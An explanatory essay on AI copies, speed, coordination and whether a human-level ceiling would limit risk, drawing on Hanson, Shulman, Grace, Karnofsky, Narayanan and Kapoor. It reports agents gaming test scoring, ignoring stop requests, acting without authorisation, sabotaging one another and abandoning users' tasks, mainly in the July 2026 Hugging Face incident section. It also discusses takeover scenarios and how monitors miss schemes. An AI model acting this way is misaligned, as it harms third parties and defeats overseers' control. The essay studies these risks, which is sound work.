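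The agents put in about ten times as many hours as two people working a normal week, so the comparison is weak evidence of who is better per hour. It shows that a company can buy a large amount of research labour at short notice for about $22 an hour. The project also had a numerical score to aim at, which suits agents that can keep trying things. Agents still need help with less clearly defined work. OpenAI has said that people had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully. If every copy of an agent needs a manager's attention several times a day, the number of managers limits the number of useful copies.

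### Speed has a price

A thousand copies of a system can search a thousand archives at once, but they can't speed up a proof in which every step depends on the one before. The time such a proof takes depends on serial speed, which is how fast one copy completes a chain of steps.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that AI systems already worked at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. *Counting AGIs* reports his reasoning that they can read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20. Larger models tend to be slower, but faster chips had roughly made up for that. Older models were measured at speeds near the bottom of that range or below it. A reader of *What will GPT-2030 look like* reported that one version of GPT-4 produced about 3,000 tokens a minute soon after its release and about 1,200 later on. If people think at 380 words a minute, those rates are six times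 and a little over twice the speed of human thought. Some recent systems are much faster. In persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI systems wrote replies of nearly 300 words in under a second.

Comparing words per minute can exaggerate how much faster a model works than a person. By that measure, a model that produces 100 tokens a second thinks about twelve times as fast as a person. But GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and a million tokens for work that takes a person an hour. At 100 tokens a second, that would take between 17 minutes and nearly three hours.

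Owners can pay to make a model run faster. A chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory for every token, so operators save money by serving many users with each fetch. Serving fewer users at once, or spreading the model over more chips, makes each copy faster but each token more expensive. In *What will GPT-2030 look like*, from June 2023, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt forecast that a model in 2030 would work about five times as fast as a person, with a range from 0.5 to 20 times. He thought its owner could raise that to 125 times by paying five times as much for each FLOP.

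Steinhardt also estimated that the organisation that trained the model could run enough copies, each at five times human speed, to do 1.8 million years of human-speed work in 2.4 months. If the owner paid to run the copies even faster, each could do a year's thinking in three days, but the same budget would buy only about 360,000 years of work. Most customers would prefer more work, but an army planning its reply to an attack or a laboratory racing a rival might well prefer the speed.

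AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that at the end of 2027 a leading company will be running a million copies at 50 times human speed on 6 per cent of its compute. It describes those systems as superintelligent, but a large speed advantage would matter even if they weren't. If officials met every morning to decide what to do, copies working at that speed would have the equivalent of seven weeks to prepare between meetings.

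### Hanson's economy of copies

*The Age of Em* (2016), by the economist Robin Hanson, gives the fullest picture of human-level minds that are copied and run fast. Hanson imagines that engineers learn to scan a human brain in enough detail to run it on a computer, creating what he calls an em. An em thinks and feels like the person it came from but is no cleverer, so his scenario fits this section's assumption of human-level intelligence almost exactly.

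Employers in the book copy whoever does each job best, and most ems descend from a few hundred people. Competition among copies drives wages down to about the cost of the hardware they run on. A typical em runs around a thousand times as fast as a human. Over a wide range of speeds, an em that runs twice as fast costs about twice as much, so employers choose a speed to suit each job. An em with a busy day ahead can make short-lived copies of itself that each do one task and then end or retire.

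Hanson expects this economy to double every month or so. Humans can no longer earn a living by working, but they own much of the capital at the start and could live well on the returns. The era might last only a year or two, but the typical em would experience it as a thousand years or more.

Gwern argues that human-level minds could transform the world through sheer numbers. A society needs millions of children and fifteen or more years of training to produce one world-champion Go player, while anyone with AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, can copy it to another computer. He finds it hard to believe that society would stay much the same if billions of human-level minds were running on ordinary devices.

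The book is good evidence that even if diminishing returns limit how intelligent AI systems become, it doesn't follow that the world will change little. It is weaker as a forecast about present AI. An em would have every human skill from its first day, including the ability to learn a job by doing it, which today's models mostly lack. It would also have human motives and a human understanding of property and law, and the comfortable retirement Hanson expects for people depends partly on these. Copies of an AI system might not share those motives, and they might not let retired humans keep their capital.

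### When thinking is no longer the slow part

The economy in *The Age of Em* can double in a month only if its factories can build more factories that quickly. Most projects contain steps like this, which faster thinking does not shorten. Thorstad's example of a program with one slow step is a case of a rule that goes back to the computer designer Gene Amdahl in 1967. If a share p of a project is thinking, and thinking becomes s times as fast, then:

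speed-up of the whole project = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If 90 per cent of a project is thinking and thinking becomes 100 times as fast, the project speeds up about 9 times. A project that took 100 weeks would then take 10 weeks of waiting and just under one week of thinking.

| Share of the project that is thinking | Thinking 10 times as fast | Thinking 100 times as fast | Thinking takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
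| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Drug trials belong near the top of the table and pure mathematics near the bottom. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* expects the physical parts of research and development to advance proportionally less by 2030 than the digital parts. It adds that people would then have a strong incentive and more resources to speed up the physical parts.

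Amdahl's law treats the slow steps as fixed, but they can often be shortened. If experiments are expensive, a laboratory with plenty of AI labour can plan each one more carefully and learn more from the results. It can also run fifty experiments at once instead of one after another, if it can afford the equipment. Some physical steps are slow partly because people take a long time to organise them. A factory may take three years to build, but part of that time goes on design, permits and waiting for replies. The law is therefore a good guide to the early effects of abundant AI labour, but becomes less accurate once people have reorganised their work around it.

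Adding researchers also brings diminishing returns, because two who don't know of each other may make the same discovery, and whoever gets there first usually takes the best ideas. Economists often model this by making the pace of research proportional to the number of researchers raised to some power below 1. With a power of one half, having a hundred times as many researchers makes research only ten times as fast. Making each of the original researchers a hundred times as fast avoids this loss, which is another reason to pay for speed.

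A hypothetical example combines the two limits. Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI laboratories have roughly 10,000 employees. Suppose that 7 million digital workers, as good at research as the staff, joined them. The number of researchers would rise about 700 times. If the speed of their thinking grew with the square root of their number, they would think about 26 times as fast. If a tenth of the work were experiments that nobody could hurry, research as a whole would go about 7.5 times as fast. With no duplication of effort, it would go 9.9 times as fast, so even a perfect division of labour would add little.

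In research, then, huge differences between the estimates of how many copies could run may matter less than they seem to, because once there are enough copies, progress is limited by how fast experiments can be run. But progress at 7.5 times the usual rate would still fit thirty years of progress into four. And some activities hardly depend on slow steps at all. A million copies can hold a million conversations, or inspect a million computers for flaws, with almost no duplicated work.

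### What the copies would be working on

Another problem with Karnofsky's scenario, raised by a critic, is how anyone would manage such a workforce. A manager given a million new staff would need job descriptions, a hierarchy and some way to stop them from undoing one another's work. A million drones watching a city might be easier to direct than a thousand bankers. Scientific results also need prototypes, trials, regulatory approval and customers before they bring in money, so the copies might not pay for their own expansion as quickly as Karnofsky supposes.

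The same critic argues that the scenario leaves out governments. The United States and China would see human-level AI coming and might regard a rival's monopoly on it as an intolerable threat. They would probably fund much of the work themselves and direct the copies towards weapons, surveillance and the control of resources rather than general science. This makes Karnofsky's scenario less likely to happen as he describes it, but offers little reassurance. A secret military site with its own power supply, built to survive missile strikes, is very close to the safe headquarters that his copies would need. A country that had fallen behind would also have a reason to rush its own system and take less care over it. The critic still finds an AI takeover plausible, and thinks it does not depend on hundreds of millions of copies.

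Grace argues that the chance of a takeover depends on how much of AI systems' cognitive labour serves their own aims, as well as on the total amount. Most copies would spend their time on work that people had asked for, such as accounts or software. That work would add to the knowledge people share, and any wages would go to the systems' owners. A population of AI systems as large as a country's might therefore do very little work aimed at taking power.

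If 7 million digital workers spent a thousandth of their effort on schemes of their own, that would equal 7,000 full-time conspirators, fewer than work for many national intelligence services. With Karnofsky's 300 million, it would equal 300,000, all working day and night. If all the copies shared one hidden aim, they could raise that share to nearly all their effort whenever they chose, so Karnofsky's argument depends heavily on his assumption that they cooperate.

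Grace describes a future in which AI does a minuscule share of the world's thinking at first and most of it only after several decades, by which time people have long experience dealing with systems that try to take power. If the number of chips doubled every year, people would have much less time to gain that experience. AI copies numbering a thousandth of the human workforce would equal it in about ten years.

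## Could copies work together better than people do?

Karnofsky's 300 million AI copies would be dangerous only if they cooperated. Grace thinks human power comes more from shared discoveries than from individual intelligence, and that better coordination has helped too. In the Stone Age, the most coordination people managed might have been several tribes meeting occasionally to trade. Now banks and instant messaging let people work with strangers across the world.

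If she is right, a single intelligent machine gains less than people tend to imagine. A system twice as intelligent as anyone alive would get a somewhat larger share of the technology everyone already uses, rather than technology twice as good, and only if people let it take part in the economy. This is a strong reason to doubt that one highly intelligent AI could take over the world if it escaped.

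But the same reasoning makes a large population of ordinary systems more worrying. If power comes mainly from cooperation, systems that cooperate much better than people could become very powerful even if none of them were brilliant, so a limit on individual intelligence would not prevent it. Grace's best guess is that AI systems will be better than people at both using humanity's stock of knowledge and coordinating.

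### What copies have in common

People who join a team can take months to learn how their colleagues work. Copies of one model start with the same knowledge, vocabulary and habits, so each can make a good guess at how another would approach a problem.

Copies can also share what they learn in ways that people can't. Suppose one copy spends an hour reading a company's records. Its owner can then save its state and start a hundred more copies that already know what it read, whereas a hundred new employees would each have to spend an hour reading. Combining knowledge is harder than duplicating it, though. If two copies have read different records, there is no simple way to merge their states, so one has to write down what it found and the other has to read it. The developer can also train the model further on what its copies have learned, which gives that knowledge to every future copy but takes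 time.

Human organisations also put a lot of effort into aligning people's interests. A salesman may hide a good lead from a colleague competing for the same bonus, and heads of department fight over budgets. Copies have no salaries or careers to protect, which removes many of these quarrels. They might still compete if training rewarded each one for completing its own task.

### Shulman's superorganisms

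*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) gives the most ambitious account of what copies could do together. It is about emulated human brains, like the ems in Hanson's book. Shulman uses "superorganism" to mean a group of related emulations whose members will each sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims, much as worker bees do for a hive.

Shulman thinks such a group would have large economic advantages. Its members could save an emulation at its most alert and productive, run a fresh copy for each short job and delete it afterwards. He estimates that this might multiply productivity severalfold on tasks that take under an hour. The group could also try different kinds of education on thousands of copies, keep the best one and delete the rest. Emulations that cared about their own survival would resist both practices.

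Copying could also solve the problem of trust. The group could test one emulation's loyalties exhaustively, by staging situations and inspecting its software, and then make as many copies as it needed. The copies' values might change with experience, as people's do, but members of a superorganism would agree to be deleted before that happened. Shulman imagines billions of copies of one tested mind staffing an army, a police force and a civil service. They would not need laws or contracts to keep them working for the same end.

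He expects competition to favour such groups. When wages are as low as in Hanson's economy, even a modest advantage in productivity lets one group outbid the rest for computers. He also gives a military example, in which a first strike would destroy the enemy but retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attacker's population. That would be a catastrophe for ordinary individuals, but a superorganism could replace its losses from saved copies once it had built new hardware, so it might still strike.

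Shulman also saw some benefits. Rival powers could police a treaty with joint teams of copies from both sides, resetting them regularly so that they couldn't pass secrets back to their own side. His main fear was that competition would reward risky changes to the emulations, until their values no longer resembled ours. He called the paper "a very brief sketch", and it contains no data.

In a 2010 talk, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, he extended the argument to intelligent software in general. Some of it fits language models well, since companies already start and stop instances of them constantly. But the argument depends on copies sharing aims, and whether copies of a language model do depends on what their aims refer to. The copies have different aims if each wants its own user's accounts finished. If they all want the same state of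 the world, they share an aim, and it hardly matters to them which copy achieves it.

### The same model with different orders

In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers gave three instances of the same model one program to rewrite, each in a different programming language, without telling any of them about the others. The instances got in one another's way and quickly assumed that the obstruction was deliberate. Having identical weights did not stop them from sabotaging one another's work and trying to lock one another out.

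How the fights ended depended on the model. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, in most of the 120 runs per model, either one agent forced out the others or the fight was never settled. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see whose version ran best, and the losers gave up the work their users had asked for.

The newer model's behaviour is better for anyone who wants the program to keep running. But it also involves agents setting aside their instructions because of a deal they made with each other, and copies would have to do the same to work together against their owners. The experiment can't show that they would, since many of these truces included a request for a person to step in.

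### A thousand copies can be worth two judges

Copies also make similar mistakes. When Anthropic started 30 agents at once on a shared programming project, 18 of them chose the same name for their part of the work. If one copy overlooks something, the others will probably overlook it too.

A standard formula from statistics measures how much this matters. Suppose n judges each estimate something, and the errors of any two have a correlation of r, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. If the errors were unrelated, averaging the estimates would divide the variance of the error (a measure of its typical size) by n. With correlated errors, the average has this share of one judge's variance:

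(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The number of independent judges who would do equally well is therefore:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Correlation between errors | 10 copies are worth | 1,000 copies are worth | Limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

The limit is 1/r, so after the first few copies more of them add almost nothing.

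Even models from different companies are highly correlated. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, and do two similar tasks. On the main task their average correlation was 0.39, which made the nine worth about 2.2 independent judges. On all three tasks, the best single model did about as well as the majority vote or better. Human annotators were much less alike, and by the same measure were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges.

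Better models may share more of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when models were wrong, the more accurate ones agreed with one another more often. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) included GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 in a later comparison. Each chose the better of two answers more than 90 per cent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three worth about 1.4 independent judges. The researchers also trained two smaller judges that differed only in the random numbers used in training, and their errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39. Exact copies of one model should be more alike than that, since they differ only in their instructions and some randomness in choosing words.

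The correlation may be even higher in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites earlier research that usually found 0.1 to 0.3 between people. Some correlation is unavoidable because an unlikely event surprises every forecaster at once. Still, a large panel with a correlation of 0.77 is equivalent to at most 1.3 independent forecasters, compared with up to five at a correlation of 0.2.

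These figures weaken the case for having a crowd of copies reach wise decisions by voting, and they also matter for plans to have AI systems check one another. They are much less relevant to work in which a single success is enough. Hossain and colleagues warn that the formula measures lost information and doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. A majority vote of the models got 84.3 per cent right, while the best single model got 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, so a reliable way to check answers could have picked out correct ones that voting missed. There is often a reliable way to check a mathematical proof or a program, so many attempts are still valuable as long as the copies don't all try the same thing.

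Thinking alike can help copies coordinate. In a pricing game run by Anthropic, agents acting as rival sellers were each supposed to maximise their own profit. Given a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without the channel, they still matched one another's prices exactly, just by watching a public list. In other tests, their similarity hurt them. Agents in a game that rewards mutual trust all betrayed one another at the same time, and in one run, agents sharing a limited computer system sent it 2.4 million job requests, of which it accepted 117.

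### When teams beat a single agent

Ten agents form 45 pairs and eighty form 3,160, so the number of possible misunderstandings grows much faster than the team. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) cites several studies in which the benefit of adding agents levelled off or reversed. The proposed explanations are repetition, lack of variety and coordination overhead.

The most careful comparison so far, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), tested 260 combinations of model, task and form of organisation, giving single agents and teams the same total compute. A team with a central coordinator did 80.8 per cent better than one agent on financial analysis, which splits easily into parts. But every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse than one agent on a planning game in which each step depends on the last.

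Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent when that agent already succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time, because there was less to gain and coordination still used up compute. By the researchers' measure, agents that worked separately and pooled their results amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times when a coordinator checked the work first. Their statistical model explains only about 37 per cent of the variation in performance, so the 45 per cent threshold is approximate.

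An owner with spare chips has no reason to hold compute fixed, even though that is the fair way to compare forms of organisation. In 2025 Anthropic reported that a lead agent with several assistants beat a single agent by 90.2 per cent on the company's own research test, and attributed most of the gain to the extra tokens. According to Epoch AI, the team used 3.75 times as many tokens as one agent. A single agent could not easily have used the extra tokens itself, because models still cope badly with very long records of their own work. Even a poorly coordinated team therefore lets an owner get more results by using more chips.

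In August 2026 Anthropic described 45 agents that searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws, sharing a forum and reviewing one another's findings. With Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Agents working separately found 21 using 6.5 million, about a third as many per token. But half of the team's discoveries were in places the company had not told the separate agents to look, and without those the two methods were about equally efficient. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches.

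Agents did worse when they depended on one another. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a computer game in 12 hours, and every game was bad. The older models wrote hundreds of conflicting contributions, so most never made it into the game. Agents running Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mainly by staying out of one another's files. Only Sonnet 5, the newest model in the test, both shared files and got its work accepted. Appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference.

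In another experiment, four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all knew favoured the worse option, and the facts that each knew alone favoured the better one. Groups of Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, and groups of the other models 17 to 36 per cent. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Agents can pass on information almost instantly, but most of these groups did not make good use of facts that only one member knew, a failure to which human committees are also prone.

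Today's AI agents do not generally work together better than people do. Their coordination is improving fast, but Anthropic says that it does not "naturally emerge" from greater intelligence.

### What 1,200 agents did in July 2026

The largest known case of AI agents cooperating without permission happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well several models could break into software. The models had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's products, and the agents were supposed to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, found that roughly 1,200 agents set up and used a shared message board. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files within about five days. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

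Many of the agents had unsolvable tasks, and they wanted to find out how the test was scored so that they could cheat. They divided up the work, and one agent issued about a tenth of all the assignments on the board during its active periods. Agents also developed conventions for pausing or vetoing one another's actions. Some took risks that would probably make them fail their own tasks, to get information for the rest. Others looked for recruits that had little of their budget left and so little to lose. This behavior weakly resembles the self-sacrifice Shulman describes, though nobody had designed the agents for it.

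METR judged that the group reached several milestones that even long-running agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. This is the best evidence yet that coordination can let a group do dangerous things that none of its members could do alone. Individual skill mattered too, because single agents made several of the key discoveries and posted them for the others to use.

The cooperation was also wasteful. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the swarm "not a perfectly coherent intelligence". Agents duplicated work, got in one another's way and ignored requests to stop. They did not find the general method of cheating they were looking for in the period METR studied, and METR could not tell how much of the coordination helped them. Most already had the answer they needed, but they had read that the scoring included a further check and spent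 days trying to get round it, although OpenAI had never switched it on. Hundreds of agents made this same mistake, and their discussions did not correct it.

The agents also didn't all share one aim. When the attack began, 533 agents were already using the board. More than 90 per cent of them soon joined in, but some refused, calling it unethical. One agent hesitated over an unauthorised step, then went ahead after another agent told it to. OpenAI concluded that its agents were too ready to adopt one another's goals. This suggests that copies may not need common aims from the start, since being stuck on similar problems and trusting one another's messages were enough to get hundreds of them to cooperate.

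People contained the incident, but late. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July and made the attack public on 16 July. OpenAI's own alarm came only on 19 July, after the agents had broken further into OpenAI's research systems. In late May, an internal team had seen agents using a message board, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several such signs. OpenAI says its current monitoring, which was not running on these tests, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

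The agents never faced defenders who knew about them from the start, so the incident can't show how they would have done against defenders who did. They also depended on OpenAI to keep them running. Early on 12 July, a large share of the runs ended, including the attack's main coordinators, and activity soon declined. METR could not establish why the runs ended.

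## What protection would a ceiling give?

A ceiling near human level would mean that AI systems never think better than a skilled professional. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor say the idea of building a "galaxy brain" and then keeping it in a box is terrifying. They think control becomes much more tractable if AI is not meaningfully more capable than people assisted by AI. That is plausible, but a ceiling would help some safeguards much more than others.

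### Checking what the systems propose

Under a ceiling, a competent person with enough time could follow any plan that a system devised, so an expert could in principle recognise a harmful step. Engineers already check each other's work like this, and a second engineer who reviews the drawings for a bridge will find most of the serious mistakes. Without a ceiling, a system far better than any engineer might produce a design that nobody could check, and people would have to either trust it or not use it.

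Experts still sometimes miss harmful steps, even when the deception takes no more than human ability. In 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found a back door in XZ Utils, a compression tool that comes with most versions of Linux. Someone using the name Jia Tan had spent more than two years earning the trust of the project's maintainer before adding the back door. Freund noticed only because logins on his machine were taking half a second too long.

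A bigger problem is the amount of output to check. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 160,000 tokens. OpenAI's models processed an estimated 19 trillion tokens a day in late 2025, and reading that much each day would take nearly 120 million people. Most of it is chat that nobody needs to check, but if a company hands its work to agents, they will also write far more than its staff can read.

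Narayanan and Kapoor argue against requiring a person to approve every AI decision, because either the person will approve decisions without scrutinizing them or the firm will lose to a less careful competitor. They prefer methods from other branches of engineering, such as audits, monitoring that calls in a person when a system behaves unexpectedly, and circuit breakers that stop it automatically. Designers can also give each system access only to what its task requires, and make its actions reversible so that people can still undo a mistake they discover late.

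Spot checks show what partial review can do. Suppose reviewers look at a random 5 per cent of an agent's actions and recognise a bad one four times in five. They then catch any single bad action with a probability of 0.05 × 0.8, or 4 per cent, and for a scheme that takes k bad actions:

chance of escaping notice = 0.96ᵏ

Reviewers miss a scheme of 100 steps less than 2 per cent of the time, but they miss a single destructive act 96 per cent of the time. The ceiling helps by keeping their success rate up. If they could no longer tell good actions from bad, checking more actions would not help.

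Even four in five may be too optimistic. Narayanan and Kapoor describe an attacker who uses AI to scan public profiles, pick out targets and write persuasive emails. None of these tasks is malicious on its own, so a reviewer who saw only one of them would have no reason to object.

Reviewers can also read the reasoning that many models write out before they act. In 2025 researchers from several leading laboratories jointly called this a valuable but fragile opportunity, because further training could make the written reasoning a worse guide to what a model is doing. It still helped METR work out much of why OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. But a ceiling on ability wouldn't keep the reasoning readable, since a system no cleverer than a person could still think in a shorthand that nobody else understands.

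### Defenders as able as their attackers

While AI is improving, an attacker with the newest model may find flaws that a defender's older model misses. Under a ceiling, both sides would eventually have equally good systems, and the defender would have some advantages, such as a software company's ability to search its own code before releasing it. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Google found security problems in open-source software more effectively by adding language models to its fuzzing tools, which feed a program strange inputs to see whether it breaks.

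But even when defenders find a flaw first, users can still be attacked before they receive the repair. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an experiment from October 2026 with the Firefox browser, whose developers publish some security fixes before users receive the update. GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, used such fixes to build working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The attacks required only one click from the victim. Firefox's developers had already found and repaired these flaws, so protecting users depended on delivering the repairs sooner rather than on better AI for finding flaws.

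The same reasoning about equal defenders applies to companies and governments. If many of them have equally able systems, perhaps none can overpower the rest. On Cold Takes, Karnofsky calls this balance of power a reasonable objection to many horror stories about AI, but he doesn't think it answers his. He argues that if AI systems have aims that differ from people's and are willing to cooperate with each other, the outcome depends on the total number and resources of AI systems compared with those of humans. The systems that people had counted on for defence would then be working against them.

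Shared faults can weaken a defence even when the systems have no hostile aims. Suppose three AI guards each miss one attack in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three miss only one attack in a thousand. If they are copies with the same blind spot, all three miss the same one in ten. Narayanan and Kapoor recall the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s because so many computers ran the same software, and they warn against relying on one model for many purposes. Using models from several companies should help, but only partly, because these models also make many of the same mistakes.

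It is unclear whether AI systems would unite against people in this way, since agents have both sabotaged one another and joined forces without permission. A ceiling on ability would not affect which behavior is more likely.

### People with good tools

Better tools could keep people close behind autonomous AI systems. Grace gives the example of an AI system making art on its own in late 2022, which would have been much faster than an artist of 2015 but perhaps hardly faster than an artist of 2022 with an image generator. If tools keep giving people the same abilities as autonomous systems, those systems may never be far ahead of people at important tasks.

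Grace does see some advantages in autonomy. Some abilities may be impossible to provide as a tool, and an agent can keep the final goal in mind at every stage. Using one's own ability is also quicker than picking up a tool, but she thinks this matters mainly for small, hurried tasks. For example, fast mental arithmetic may help someone buy cheaper groceries, but a person choosing a mortgage has time to find a calculator.

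Trust also gives employers a reason to choose people when the difference in ability is small. Nobody understands AI systems well enough to be sure what they value or how they will behave, so employing one carries a risk even if it turns out to be harmless. Grace expects employers who care about this risk to choose a person with tools if the person is nearly as good. An employer offered a system ten times better would probably take the risk. A ceiling would keep the gap small, which would slow any loss of control and give governments time to counter it, perhaps by subsidising human involvement.

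Speed can reopen the gap between people and AI even when the AI's judgment is no better. An insurance clerk might spend nine minutes thinking about each claim and her software one minute doing the rest, so that she settles six an hour. An autonomous system might take two minutes per claim and settle thirty. Even if her software were instant, she would settle fewer than seven. Her employer may be tempted to replace her even though her decisions are sound.

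Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* summarises Narayanan and Kapoor's view as a prediction that there is no fast path to AI so general and intelligent that it departs from the pattern of past technologies, and a choice by people to resist the temptation to take humans out of the loop and skimp on other safety measures. A ceiling near the human level would do much to make the prediction come true, but people would still have to choose to keep humans in the loop and maintain the other safety measures.

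Narayanan and Kapoor expect the market to push people towards the right choice, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. They cite self-driving cars, where Waymo was cautious and leads the industry on safety, while the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. They concede that the market didn't work this way in social media, where it is much harder to trace harm to a product.

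In its reply, the AI Futures Project argues that the boldest users, not the most careful, set the pace of adoption. Hospitals have been slow to adopt AI for predicting sepsis, for instance, but one study found that 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, largely without going through their institutions. The doctors were still making the decisions, so this is better evidence that AI spreads fast than that people will give up control to it. The case for human control is weakest in war, where a slow decision can be fatal, and Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their essay.

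### Time to respond

If no system could be much smarter than a human professional, no single system could invent a weapon decades ahead of everyone else's. A large population of such systems might still develop such a weapon first, but they would need experiments and factories, which other people might notice.

A ceiling would also give safety researchers a fixed target. The best models have been gaining about 14 points a year on the Epoch index, so during a two-year study they improve by about 28 points, more than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. If models stopped improving, a method that worked on last year's model would have a good chance of working on this year's, and researchers could spend a decade correcting its faults.

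Narayanan and Kapoor also expect ordinary use to provide warnings. They imagine a robot sent to the shop to get paperclips "as quickly as possible". If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let it make important decisions.

That works for a system whose bad behavior is noticeable. A deceptive one might behave well until people trusted it, which doesn't require superhuman cunning. Aldrich Ames, a Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) officer, sold secrets to Moscow for nine years and passed two lie-detector tests during that time. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem, partly because developers can examine the inside of a model. The CIA couldn't examine Ames's mind in this way, but the access helps developers only as far as they can interpret what they find.

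Karnofsky also expects warning signs, but he doubts that people could always act on them in time. He compares the situation to a civil war or revolution, in which people quickly go from not fighting to fighting once they see a chance to win together. Until then, in his scenario, the AI systems mostly behave. A few cause trouble, but the world goes on using AI because it is profitable. Any headquarters the AI systems set up would officially belong to human allies, so the authorities might not realise how serious the threat was.

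People also ignore warnings that are fairly clear. The AI Futures Project recalls early March 2020, when simple extrapolation suggested that the new coronavirus would cause a pandemic, but others argued that most such scares come to nothing. OpenAI failed to act on several signs in the weeks before its agents attacked Hugging Face. A ceiling could give society years to prepare, but those years would help little if people took the lack of progress as proof that they were safe.

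### What happens when followers catch up

A ceiling would also change the competition between developers. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, have lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. The average gap was 8 points on Epoch AI's index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had put the lag at three months in October 2025, so open-weight models have roughly kept pace without narrowing the gap.

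*How far behind are open models?* compares results on public and private tests and suggests that the public tests understate open models' lag by almost a factor of two. In cyber security, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October 2026.

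If the best closed models stopped improving and open models kept gaining 14 points a year, the open models would close the 8-point gap in about seven months. If the real gap is twice as large, closing it would take a little over a year. Developers of open models might progress more slowly without a leader to learn from, but they would know that the leader's level was reachable.

A ceiling would reassure anyone who fears that one company or country will dominate the rest by having a better model, because a leader whose rivals catch up within months has little time to build a lasting advantage. Coming first would also be worth less, so developers who believed in the ceiling would have less reason to skip safety tests. But a permanent limit could look just like a temporary setback to developers, and those who suspected a setback would keep racing.

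Companies with equally capable models would still be unequal if some had more chips. A company with ten million chips can run a thousand times as many copies of a model as one with ten thousand. If nobody could build a better model, rivals would compete for chips and electricity instead. A leader might then stay ahead for longer, because building a data centre takes years, whereas copying a model takes minutes.

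As followers caught up, the same ability would reach people whom nobody supervises. The owner of a closed model can refuse a request or cut off a customer, but nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the safeguards on open models are easy to bypass, and that AISI warns that defenders have less time to prepare for new kinds of attack.

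For now, defenders with access to the best closed models have a head start of several months over attackers who depend on open ones. A ceiling would end that head start, but it would also stop attackers from gaining new abilities. Defenders could then eventually fix all the flaws in old software that a system at the ceiling can find, though new software would keep bringing new flaws.

### Limiting power instead of intelligence

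Narayanan and Kapoor propose reducing the threat without relying on a ceiling, by stopping capability from turning into power. A system that has the skill to empty a bank account can't do it if the bank lets it only read the balance. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they say that people who fear superintelligence have little hope of limiting its power and so concentrate on alignment, which means getting a powerful system to act as people intend.

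Narayanan and Kapoor are more hopeful. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they argue that many limits on AI's power lie outside the systems, so a system can't remove them by improving its own design. They add that achieving control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

Grace's comparison of advanced AI to corporations partly supports the view that a ceiling would give protection. Corporations do things far beyond any individual's ability, their goals differ somewhat from the public's, and they seek power. This causes real problems, but people and other organised groups have so far kept corporations within bounds. However, a corporation is made up of people, and employees can refuse an order or tell the press. An owner or a government couldn't count on copies of an AI system to do either.

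Narayanan and Kapoor recommend a policy of resilience, an idea they take from Marchant and Stevens, who study how to govern new technologies. It means improving society's capacity to deal with harm instead of trying to foresee and prevent every case. Governments could fund research on AI's risks, protect whistleblowers, require companies to report accidents and encourage defenders to adopt AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think such measures would help however AI develops.

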